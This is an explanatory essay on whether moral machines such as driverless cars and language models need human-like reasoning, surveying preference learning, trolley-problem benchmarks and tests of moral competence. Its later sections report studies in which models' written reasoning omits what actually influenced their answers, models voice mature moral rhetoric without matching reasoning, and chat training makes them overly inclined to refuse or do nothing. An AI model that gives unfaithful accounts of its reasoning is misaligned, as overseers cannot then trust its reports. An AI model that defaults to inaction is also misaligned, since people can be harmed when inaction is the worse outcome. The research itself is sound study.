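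In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling discuss how a machine might get that knowledge. They start from a proposal by Brenden Lake and colleagues that AI should learn how the world works, using something like people's intuitive physics and psychology, rather than only recognise patterns. Lake's example is the video game Frostbite. The AI systems he discusses needed hundreds of hours of play to do well, while most people play reasonably well within minutes. People can also switch quickly to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible, because they understand the game.

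Burr and Keeling think it makes sense for a machine to combine "model-free" habits with "model-based" planning, which resemble the two processes in Cushman's account of human moral judgement. The machine could use habits when time is short and planning when the situation is strange.

In such a car, a learned response would trigger hard braking for any large, unexpected object while the planner worked out that somebody must be carrying the mattress. This helps with an old objection by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which Burr and Keeling discuss: if a robot builds a detailed model before it acts, the world may have changed by the time it moves. A car loses less by waiting for its planner if it is already braking. The planner could also have detected an open removal van before the bend and slowed the car, which might have prevented the dilemma.

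Machine ethicists call designs that start from principles "top-down" and those that learn from examples "bottom-up". In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan report that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen think hybrids of the two are the most promising. One hybrid is Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, which has the rules of war as fixed constraints. A learning module can tighten those constraints based on the results of the weapon's actions.

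Graff thinks hybrids have the problems of both rules and learning. If the rules always take priority, the machine will mishandle cases they leave out, but if the learned part can overrule them, nobody can be sure what the machine will do. Arkin's design suggests a partial solution, because its learning module can only make the machine more restrained. Similarly, a car could let a learned component slow it down but not break a rule. The car would then handle some surprises better without being able to invent its own exceptions. This wouldn't always work, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the lorry behind to hit it.

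A car with a hybrid system would have a fast process and a slow one, as a human driver does. But any agent that has to act quickly in some situations and accurately in others has a reason to use both, so the resemblance doesn't show that the car needs to copy the steps of human thought.

### Kurshan's argument from brain architecture

The argument for the *same architecture* goes further and concerns how the parts of the system fit together. Kurshan points out that the brain has no single moral centre. Different regions work out what other people intend, attach values to the options and respond to what is emotionally important, while the anterior cingulate cortex helps to compare the alternatives. These systems cooperate and compete, and a small change in the balance between them can change the verdict. For example, people are more likely to choose the harm-minimising option when the question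 is put to them in a foreign language.

This is the evidence behind Kurshan's claim that full alignment may require human-like general intelligence. It suggests that human verdicts depend on how human brains work, but it doesn't follow that a machine's verdicts should depend on the same things. If a car swerved when its passenger spoke English but stayed on course when she spoke her native Spanish, its engineers would treat this as a fault.

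The findings also give engineers little idea of what to build. Kurshan reports that people with amygdala damage from a rare genetic disease have trouble making harm-minimising choices, but that psychopaths, whose amygdala is less active during moral decisions, are more likely to make them. There may be a good explanation for the difference, but until someone finds it, knowing that the amygdala matters won't help an engineer decide what an artificial one should do.

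Kurshan denies that an AI has to copy the human brain. Kurshan notes that evolution has produced very different brains, such as the octopus's, which is much more distributed than ours, and warns that several of the human brain's survival mechanisms would be dangerous in an AI. Kurshan instead proposes hardware that learns its own organisation through feedback, with moral principles and something like empathy built in. The aim is moral judgement more reliable than a human's.

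With these concessions, Kurshan gives up the demand that a moral AI have the same architecture as the brain. Kurshan still claims that it needs several functions, such as predicting what people intend and resolving conflicts between values, and that its designers must make them work together. This is much more plausible. Better coordination between the Uber car's parts, which didn't have to resemble parts of a brain, might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe.

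### One job, different mechanisms

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a brain or a computer: the problem it solves (the computational level), the steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries out those steps (the implementation level). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses these levels to compare ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer.

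When a ball rolls into the road, a driver and a driverless car both have to estimate whether a child will follow. The driver may remember chasing balls herself, while the car uses statistics from recorded traffic and runs on chips instead of neurons. If their predictions are equally good, they are functionally equivalent for this purpose, meaning that they do the same job in different ways. Requiring the same process roughly means requiring likeness at Marr's algorithmic level, while requiring the same architecture concerns the implementation. If only the job matters, a dependable machine doesn't have to meet either requirement.

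Defenders of brain-like AI can reply that nobody knows in advance which details matter. Mineault and colleagues warn that relying on the computational or algorithmic level alone might leave out whatever makes the brain robust. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of them describes an image classifier that correctly identified his dog as a chihuahua. After he added carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, the program labelled the dog a microwave with high confidence. According to the essay, larger datasets and more computing power have not solved this problem.

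Two systems can give the same answers on every ordinary picture and completely different answers on an altered one. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a machine will handle everything a person would. This gives engineers a reason to study how brains avoid the mistake, but not to assume that only a brain-like machine can avoid it. A car with a laser scanner can detect something solid in its path even if the camera software misidentifies it as a microwave.

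Copying the human process may also hold a machine back. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, a blog post for Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Cheung (2026) argues that a system forced to process information exactly as people do will be limited to human performance. The example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A human would have had about a one-in-10,000 chance of playing it, and AlphaGo went on to win. Cheung would judge AI by whether it achieves what people care about rather than whether it thinks like them.

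Cheung's point is about capability, and it applies better to some parts of driving than to others. Reacting faster than any human nervous system, as Waymo says its car did in Santa Monica, plainly makes a car better. Choosing whom to endanger is different, because there is no equivalent of winning a game to show that a strange moral choice was right. Other road users also have to anticipate what the car will do, and a brilliant manoeuvre that no human would attempt might frighten another driver into a crash.

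### Would a brain-like AI be easier to trust?

Some researchers think AI modelled on the brain would be safer because it would be familiar. People spend their lives predicting other people, so they might be able to predict a machine with a similar mind. If it had human-like social drives, such as a desire for company and approval, people might also be able to raise it well, as they do children. Mineault and colleagues, too, see an advantage in "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on what we know of humans and other animals.

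A brain-like machine would be usefully familiar, but it could also share human cruelty. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and that a straightforward copy of the brain would have these faults too. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't solve the problem. A small error in the copy could change its behaviour, and so could different experiences, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. A nearly human machine might be especially hard to handle, because people would trust their instincts about it in the cases where those instincts were wrong.

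Good behaviour also depends on a person's surroundings. Most people live among neighbours who can disapprove of them and police who can arrest them. The same people might behave much worse if they had no equals and nobody could stop them. An AI running in thousands of cars at once wouldn't have a normal human social life, so human drives might not affect its behaviour as they affect a person's.

Researchers working on brain-like AI don't assume that resembling the brain guarantees safety. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, which opens a series on brain-like general AI, treats its safety as an unsolved technical problem. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers which human motives would be worth copying into an AI. One example is a person who is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses. She may have learned it to impress the cool older children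 at school, or because she loved the films. The essay suggests that the second kind of motive helps explain why some people want to find out the truth and share it. Even a designer who wanted to copy human drives would therefore have to choose among them.

Mineault and colleagues favour such selective copying. They want AI to perceive as robustly as the brain, cooperate and understand other minds, without the brain's prejudices. The Transmitter essay says, "We don't have to import brains wholesale". But researchers need a standard of good behaviour that doesn't come from the brain to decide which features to keep. They also need to understand the features they want to copy, and the essay admits that neuroscientists don't yet know why people are so hard to fool with noisy pictures.

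Burr and Keeling take a similar view of human moral reasoning. They see no benefit in giving a machine our tendency to favour our own group, or in making its decisions worse after a long day. But they also worry that a machine that reasoned too differently from us would be inflexible. And nobody knows how to design an ideal moral reasoner instead, because philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and principles that seem excellent in one setting can have shocking results in another.

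Their best reason for some likeness is that people affected by a decision deserve an explanation they can understand. The family of the man on the pavement would learn little from hearing that 0.891 is greater than 0.5. They could at least argue with the statement that the car believed three men were behind the mattress and turned to avoid killing them. A machine that planned with something like beliefs and intentions could give that sort of explanation, but it would help only if it accurately described why the car turned and wasn't a plausible story the software produced afterwards. This is a good argument for making a car's reasons intelligible, but it doesn't require the car to reach its decisions by the same steps as a human driver.

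### A safe car instead of a moral one

All these designs assume that the car should make moral decisions in some sense. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject this assumption in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They quote the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who thinks the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can "detect and resolve morally charged situations in human-like ways". They reply that lawnmowers and ovens can also hurt people, and that engineers made these safer with guards and warning lights, not moral reasoning. If the goal is safety, they think engineers should talk about safe robots rather than moral ones. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

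They also distinguish being in a morally important situation from having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, analyses emergency calls for patterns in the caller's speech and breathing that suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the human operator, who makes the decision.

Traffic law already sets how fast people may drive, when they must give way and whether they may drive after drinking, so drivers don't have to make these moral judgements themselves. Burr and Keeling similarly point out that legal institutions let people behave acceptably without working out the moral case for every rule. A car can follow such rules too. For the rare emergencies that no law covers, one could even let the car choose at random and leave compensation to no-fault insurance.

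Part of the dispute is about what "artificial moral agent" means. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists, say that their field includes "implicitly ethical" machines, which are designed to avoid unethical consequences. By that definition, a well-designed car is already an artificial moral agent, even if it never represents a moral principle. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term for machines that represent ethics explicitly. They imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller group because this maximises happiness. Such a car would make an explicit moral judgement by simple counting. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version today, though they leave open whether anybody should.

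The lawnmower comparison has a more serious weakness. A guard on the blade makes the mower safer for everybody, but "make it safe" doesn't tell a car how much room to leave a cyclist when leaving more puts other people at greater risk. Still, people can settle such trade-offs before the car leaves the factory. The car then has to contain the result of their moral reasoning, as Geisslinger's planner contains its weights, but it doesn't have to reason morally itself.

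Supporters of moral machines argue that complex robots will meet situations their makers can't predict, so the makers can't decide everything beforehand. van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we can restrict where such machines operate. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's next move, but it could only play Go. An operator can similarly keep its cars to mapped streets, low speeds and good weather. This would prevent a lot of surprises, but the operator can't control who else uses the street, and someone might carry a mattress across it. People can set the car's moral weights in advance, but the car itself has to identify what is in front of it as it drives.

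## If a machine learns from human verdicts, does it reason as people do?

Geisslinger's team chose the moral weights in its planner by hand. Engineers can instead let a program work out the weights from people's choices. They show people pairs of options, record which one each person prefers, and train the program to predict and follow those preferences. With this method, called preference learning, nobody has to say what makes one option better than another. The goal is for the program to reach the same verdicts as people, and some researchers hope that it will also capture the way people decide.

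### How choices become a score

A common form of preference learning uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one option to the other:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and if A is two points ahead, 88%. The values that Sütfeld's team calculated for obstacles in its driving simulator work the same way.

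A neural network called the reward model produces the scores. It takes in a description of a scene and a possible action, and its scores are arbitrary at first. Each time a person chooses between two actions, training adjusts the network to score the chosen action a little higher relative to the other. After enough choices, the network can score actions in scenes that nobody has judged. Engineers then train a second network, called the policy, to pick the car's actions. The policy tries different actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chatbot developers often use the same two stages, with written answers instead of driving actions.

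The reward model learns which action people chose but not why. Suppose that in every training scene the larger group was in the car's lane, and people wanted the car to avoid that group. The network might learn to avoid large groups or to leave its lane, and either pattern would fit the data perfectly. More data would help only if they included scenes in which the two patterns lead to different choices. Graff's robot had the same problem with gluten-free bread.

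### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied preference learning to the swerve dilemma. Their program is meant to take over when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 collision scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, how many passengers it has and how many pedestrians are in each of the three directions. The program therefore doesn't have to infer that people are present, such as men behind a mattress, because the team has already counted them.

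A rulebook gave two answers for each scenario. The "utilitarian" answer was whichever action would hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course, a much cruder reading of Kant than Singh's. The program reliably learned the Kantian answer, but it could have done so without using any information about the scene, so the team treated this result only as a check that the training software worked.

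Two people who had never formally studied either theory supplied the preferences by looking at pairs of simulated manoeuvres and saying which was more ethical. The reward model's scores made up 70% of the program's reward, and a built-in safety term made up the rest. After two million training steps, the program matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). The team then removed the human feedback and trained the program on a reward they had written themselves. Its agreement with the utilitarian answer peaked at 90.3%.

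The two percentages probably don't come from the same measurement, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%. The higher figure also isn't much of an achievement, because one line of ordinary code could find the utilitarian answer every time from the pedestrian counts alone, which are already among the 40 numbers. But the size of the difference suggests that the program went wrong because of the human feedback, or how it learned from it, and not because the task was too hard.

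Mbrice and colleagues think the program faithfully learned what the two raters valued. They report that in about half of the scenarios it chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded, over the utilitarian answer. They also interpret the raters' preference for inaction as omission bias. They conclude that this kind of training teaches ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it.

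The program's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation very well. In the 200 scenarios, it did swerve right but never left, though left was the utilitarian answer in 100 of them. A person who admires self-sacrifice, or who dislikes taking action, has no obvious reason to prefer right to left. The rulebook also counts only pedestrians, so a car that killed its passengers to spare pedestrians would be following the rulebook. A caption in the paper gives a more mundane explanation, that the reward model overfitted to "human preference noise", meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small set of answers. The paper doesn't include figures on how often the raters chose self-sacrifice, which would help to settle the matter.

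Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding comes from two raters and may not hold for people in general. It also concerns the raters' verdicts rather than their reasons. If a rater chose a manoeuvre because it looked heroic, the network received only the choice and the numbers that described the scene. It could learn which numbers tended to go with that choice, but its training included no information about what heroism was.

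Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including members of the Moral Machine team, had drawn on far more people's judgments in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). Their software learned from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. It modeled each voter's preferences and combined these models into one for the whole group. In a new dilemma, it picked the option that the group would probably elect. A car that followed such a vote would have a better claim to legitimacy than one that followed two students, but it would also inherit the website's faults, such as visitors' apparent preference for people of high status. This software also learned only verdicts, since an election result doesn't include the voters' reasons.

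### Language models on the same dilemmas

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. They aren't motion planners, but they have learned from far more human moral judgement than any car has.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine to 75 versions of models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, among others. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the largest about 1,000 billion. Each version judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto then calculated its preferences on nine features, much as the Moral Machine team had done for people, and measured how far they were from the human average:

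distance = √(sum of the squared gaps on the nine features)

For example, if a model's preference for the young was 0.3 weaker than people's, its preference for larger groups was 0.4 stronger, and its other seven preferences matched exactly, the distance would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Larger models were closer to people, roughly following the law:

distance ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models, and small models varied a great deal. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than others of the same size, especially among the smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones after Takemoto allowed for size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025,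 so a trend had little time to appear.

Takemoto calls this the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment", but LaCroix's objection to benchmarks applies. The measure counts any difference from the human average as an error, so a model that ignored social status would score worse than one that shared the visitors' preference for executives over homeless people. A typical visitor from Japan would also differ from that average.

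Another test, on stranger dilemmas, found much less agreement. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 trolley cases from Absurd Trolley Problems, an online game in which players had cast over 100 million votes. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The highest rate of agreement with the majority of players was only 59%, compared with about half for a coin toss.

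Every model would pull the lever to save five people by killing one, as would 73% of players. Every model would also pull it to save five people by sacrificing itself, but only 38% of players would. (Elsewhere the paper says 82% of the public favoured self-sacrifice, which contradicts its own table of votes.) Part of the gap may exist because a language model gives up nothing when it says it would die for strangers. The instructions may also explain part of it, because they told each model to answer as an ethics expert, while the players answered for themselves.

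Adding a short instruction could change the models' answers greatly. When Ding and colleagues told the models to follow utilitarianism, they pulled the lever in 82% of cases on average, but when told to put family loyalty first, they pulled it in only 31%. People would probably change their answers too if they had to argue from a given philosophy. Still, if a manufacturer put such a model in a car, whoever wrote the instructions would strongly influence what it did. So it makes little sense to ask what a language model's moral view is without specifying its instructions.

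In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question. Cheung and her colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If they are right, training meant to bring a model closer to what people want can also exaggerate a human bias. This may be because people generally prefer a cautious chatbot, and the model then applies that caution when doing nothing means that more people die.

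Models also have trouble representing disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when people largely agreed with one another. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion, and they justified their answers with a narrower set of values than people used. So a model can do well on a test of mostly easy cases and still be a poor guide to the cases people argue about.

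### Do matching verdicts reveal a matching process?

A model that matched people on every dilemma might still work in a completely different way. Block's imaginary machine, for example, looks up its answers in an enormous table. Researchers can look for such differences in a real model by asking for more than its verdict.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. In its four versions, the doctor stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Each person in an earlier study had read one version, then rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b,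 an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Each model answered 200 times per version, posing as people of various ages.

In one comparison, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. The models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated with theirs at between 0.90 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. However, each correlation was calculated from only four pairs of averages, one for each version of the story. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who stayed silent almost identically to the one who went to the newspaper.

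People and models differed on the motives. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Who gave the ratings | Moral character | Sense of duty | Wish to help | Wish to harm the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
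| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, and thought the doctor was acting from duty. But they saw no greater wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. All five models gave higher ratings for the wish to help, and three gave slightly lower ratings for hostility. When people suspected hostility, they tended to rate the doctor's character a little lower. This link was weaker in four of the models.

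These results don't show how people or models reached their ratings. Wu and Dreher point out that each respondent gave all the ratings together, so nobody knows whether a judgement about motive led to the judgement about character or followed from it. They also used only one story. But the differences could matter in new cases. If a model gives little weight to hostile motives, it may agree with people about an honest whistleblower but disagree with them about a spiteful one. A researcher who compared only the character ratings would not expect that disagreement.

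One could also ask the model to explain its verdicts. A Google DeepMind study, *A moral Turing test*, tested whether people could tell if a human or a language model had written a justification for a moral choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. A human-sounding explanation is weak evidence of human reasoning, though, because language models learn from human explanations as well as human verdicts.

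*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that 13 models gave in six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem, with the actions they chose. It sorts the models' answers, more than 600 in all, by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first stage reason about avoiding punishment. At the fourth they appeal to rules and social order, and at the fifth and sixth to general principles such as human rights. By the paper's rough figures, about half of adults reason at the fourth stage and about 20% at the top two, but 86% of the models' answers were at the top two.

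The models' reasons generally fitted their actions, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly gave high-minded reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches a model to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning.

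Kohlberg's stages are an awkward tool for showing this because they classify people's reasons, not their choices. Someone might refuse to steal a drug for his dying wife because he fears prison or because he respects everyone's rights, so the refusal by itself doesn't belong to any stage. Another weakness is that other language models did the sorting. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares judging of this kind to "having the students mark each other's homework".

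There is stronger evidence that a model's explanation can fail to reflect what produced its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments on several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, whose written reasoning often left out things that had influenced their answers. But this doesn't clearly set models apart from people, since most people couldn't explain why they judged Hauser's trolley cases differently from one another. So whether a model's stated reasons match its choices can't show whether its process is like ours.

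### When the wording changes the verdict

Researchers can also learn about the process behind a verdict by changing a detail and seeing whether the verdict changes. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to short descriptions of what someone had done. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet." Seven models then rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 7.

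Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them. The effect was largest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B, whose ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. For GPT-5.1, the changes were only +0.12 and −0.24. Remorse, though a negative emotion, tended to make an action more acceptable.

An emotion can be a good reason to think differently of someone, so Saim and Jiang also ran a stricter test, using groups of four claims that differ by a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group, so it gave no reason to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. Yet with negative emotions, Llama 3.1 8B reversed the order in 20%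 of the groups, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 3% to 4%.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't have this weakness, but their evidence is thin. Four people rated 100 of the everyday actions, and nobody rated the groups of claims. The average human rating rose slightly whether the emotion was positive (by 0.20) or negative (by 0.25). Those changes are about as large as GPT-5.1's, so the contrast is mainly between people and the smaller models. The four raters also disagreed. With negative emotions, one person's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85.

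Saim and Jiang suggest that people's emotions affect how they write about right and wrong, and that models pick up the associations from the text. This is a simpler explanation of the models' reactions than the fast, emotional process in dual-process theory, although the reactions look much like that process. A model can therefore show an apparently emotional bias without having any emotions. This makes it hard to infer from human-like mistakes that a model has the same feelings as people, or even that it uses the same process.

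All these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. The models Kasat's group tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest in Saim and Jiang's experiment were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' faults in these experiments mostly shrink in larger or more capable models, so they may be rarer now. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges the best models "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". That could well be true of the answers they give, but it is harder to say whether good answers to known problems are a reason to trust a model with new ones.

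### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argue that researchers should test moral competence as well as moral performance. Moral performance means giving appropriate answers, and moral competence means giving them because of the relevant considerations. Suppose one car at the bend swerves because there are three people in its lane and only one on the pavement, while another swerves because the pavement is more brightly lit. They perform equally well here, but the second car will hit the three people if they are standing in the brighter light.

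Competence matters for dependability because it helps predict what a system will do in untested situations. But it is hard to detect in language models, which were trained on most of the famous dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them. A model's answer that it would divert the trolley may come from reasoning about the case or only from repeating its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

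They propose tests that make imitation harder. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, describes several. Researchers should write cases that aren't in any model's training data, such as one about a family whose relationships artificial insemination has complicated. They should also ask the same question in different forms, because some models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open versions. Most importantly, they should vary both the details of a case that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference.

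For the car at the bend, engineers could vary how many people are in the lane, how likely each is to die and whether the man on the pavement is already in danger. A competent system's choice should depend on these things. They could also change the colour of the man's coat, the day of the week or the order in which the software lists the options, and the choice should stay the same. They would need both kinds of change, because the "Kantian" program that always stayed on course would pass the second test only because nothing affected its choice, including the number of people in the lane.

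Few existing tests do all this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. Such scenarios can't test what Graff calls moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing those facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tried to test it by burying the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics on ordinary ethical vignettes, but several did worse on these new scenarios. The mattress case is difficult for the same reason, since the car has to notice the three men without being told about them.

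*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores the steps of a model's written reasoning as well as its conclusion. This can catch a model that reaches a sensible verdict through a silly argument, but it can't establish competence if the written steps didn't produce the verdict.

People and cultures disagree about which considerations matter and how much. Haas and colleagues have no test that solves this problem of pluralism, but they suggest that researchers may need separate evaluations for different cultures. The problem is smaller than it sounds for a car, because people agree that some considerations are irrelevant. They disagree about whether the car should spare the young, but nobody thinks it should choose by the colour of someone's coat.

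### Why competence need not be human

Haas and colleagues' definition does not require a human mechanism. A driver might hesitate to turn towards the man on the pavement because the thought horrifies her. A motion planner might multiply the harm to him by 1.12 because the car would be redirecting a danger onto someone who was safe. Both respond to the same consideration, so both could be competent in this respect.

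Some tests of moral competence don't use people as the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values the system should follow. Brophy likewise judges language models by what they do, because nobody can inspect their inner workings well enough. The ten criteria Brophy uses include sensitivity to context.

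*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding view, that only an agent with motives, responsibility and concern for others can be morally competent. Current language models don't meet that standard. But it comes close to defining a moral agent, and a machine doesn't have to be one to be dependable. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, doesn't think today's systems are competent even in the weaker sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

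People still have to decide which considerations are relevant. A machine that responded consistently to facts no human cared about would not be morally competent. Competence therefore requires some agreement with people's considered judgement about what matters, but it doesn't require the machine to weigh those things as a brain does, or to repeat verdicts that people give only because of the question's wording.

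Copying human verdicts may even make competence harder to check. Engineers can see that Geisslinger's planner takes account of the risk to a cyclist because that risk is a term in its formula. A network trained on millions of human choices may handle more varied cases, and its answers may sound much more like a person's, but engineers have to work out what it responds to by changing one detail at a time and watching what it does. They can only test the details they think to change.
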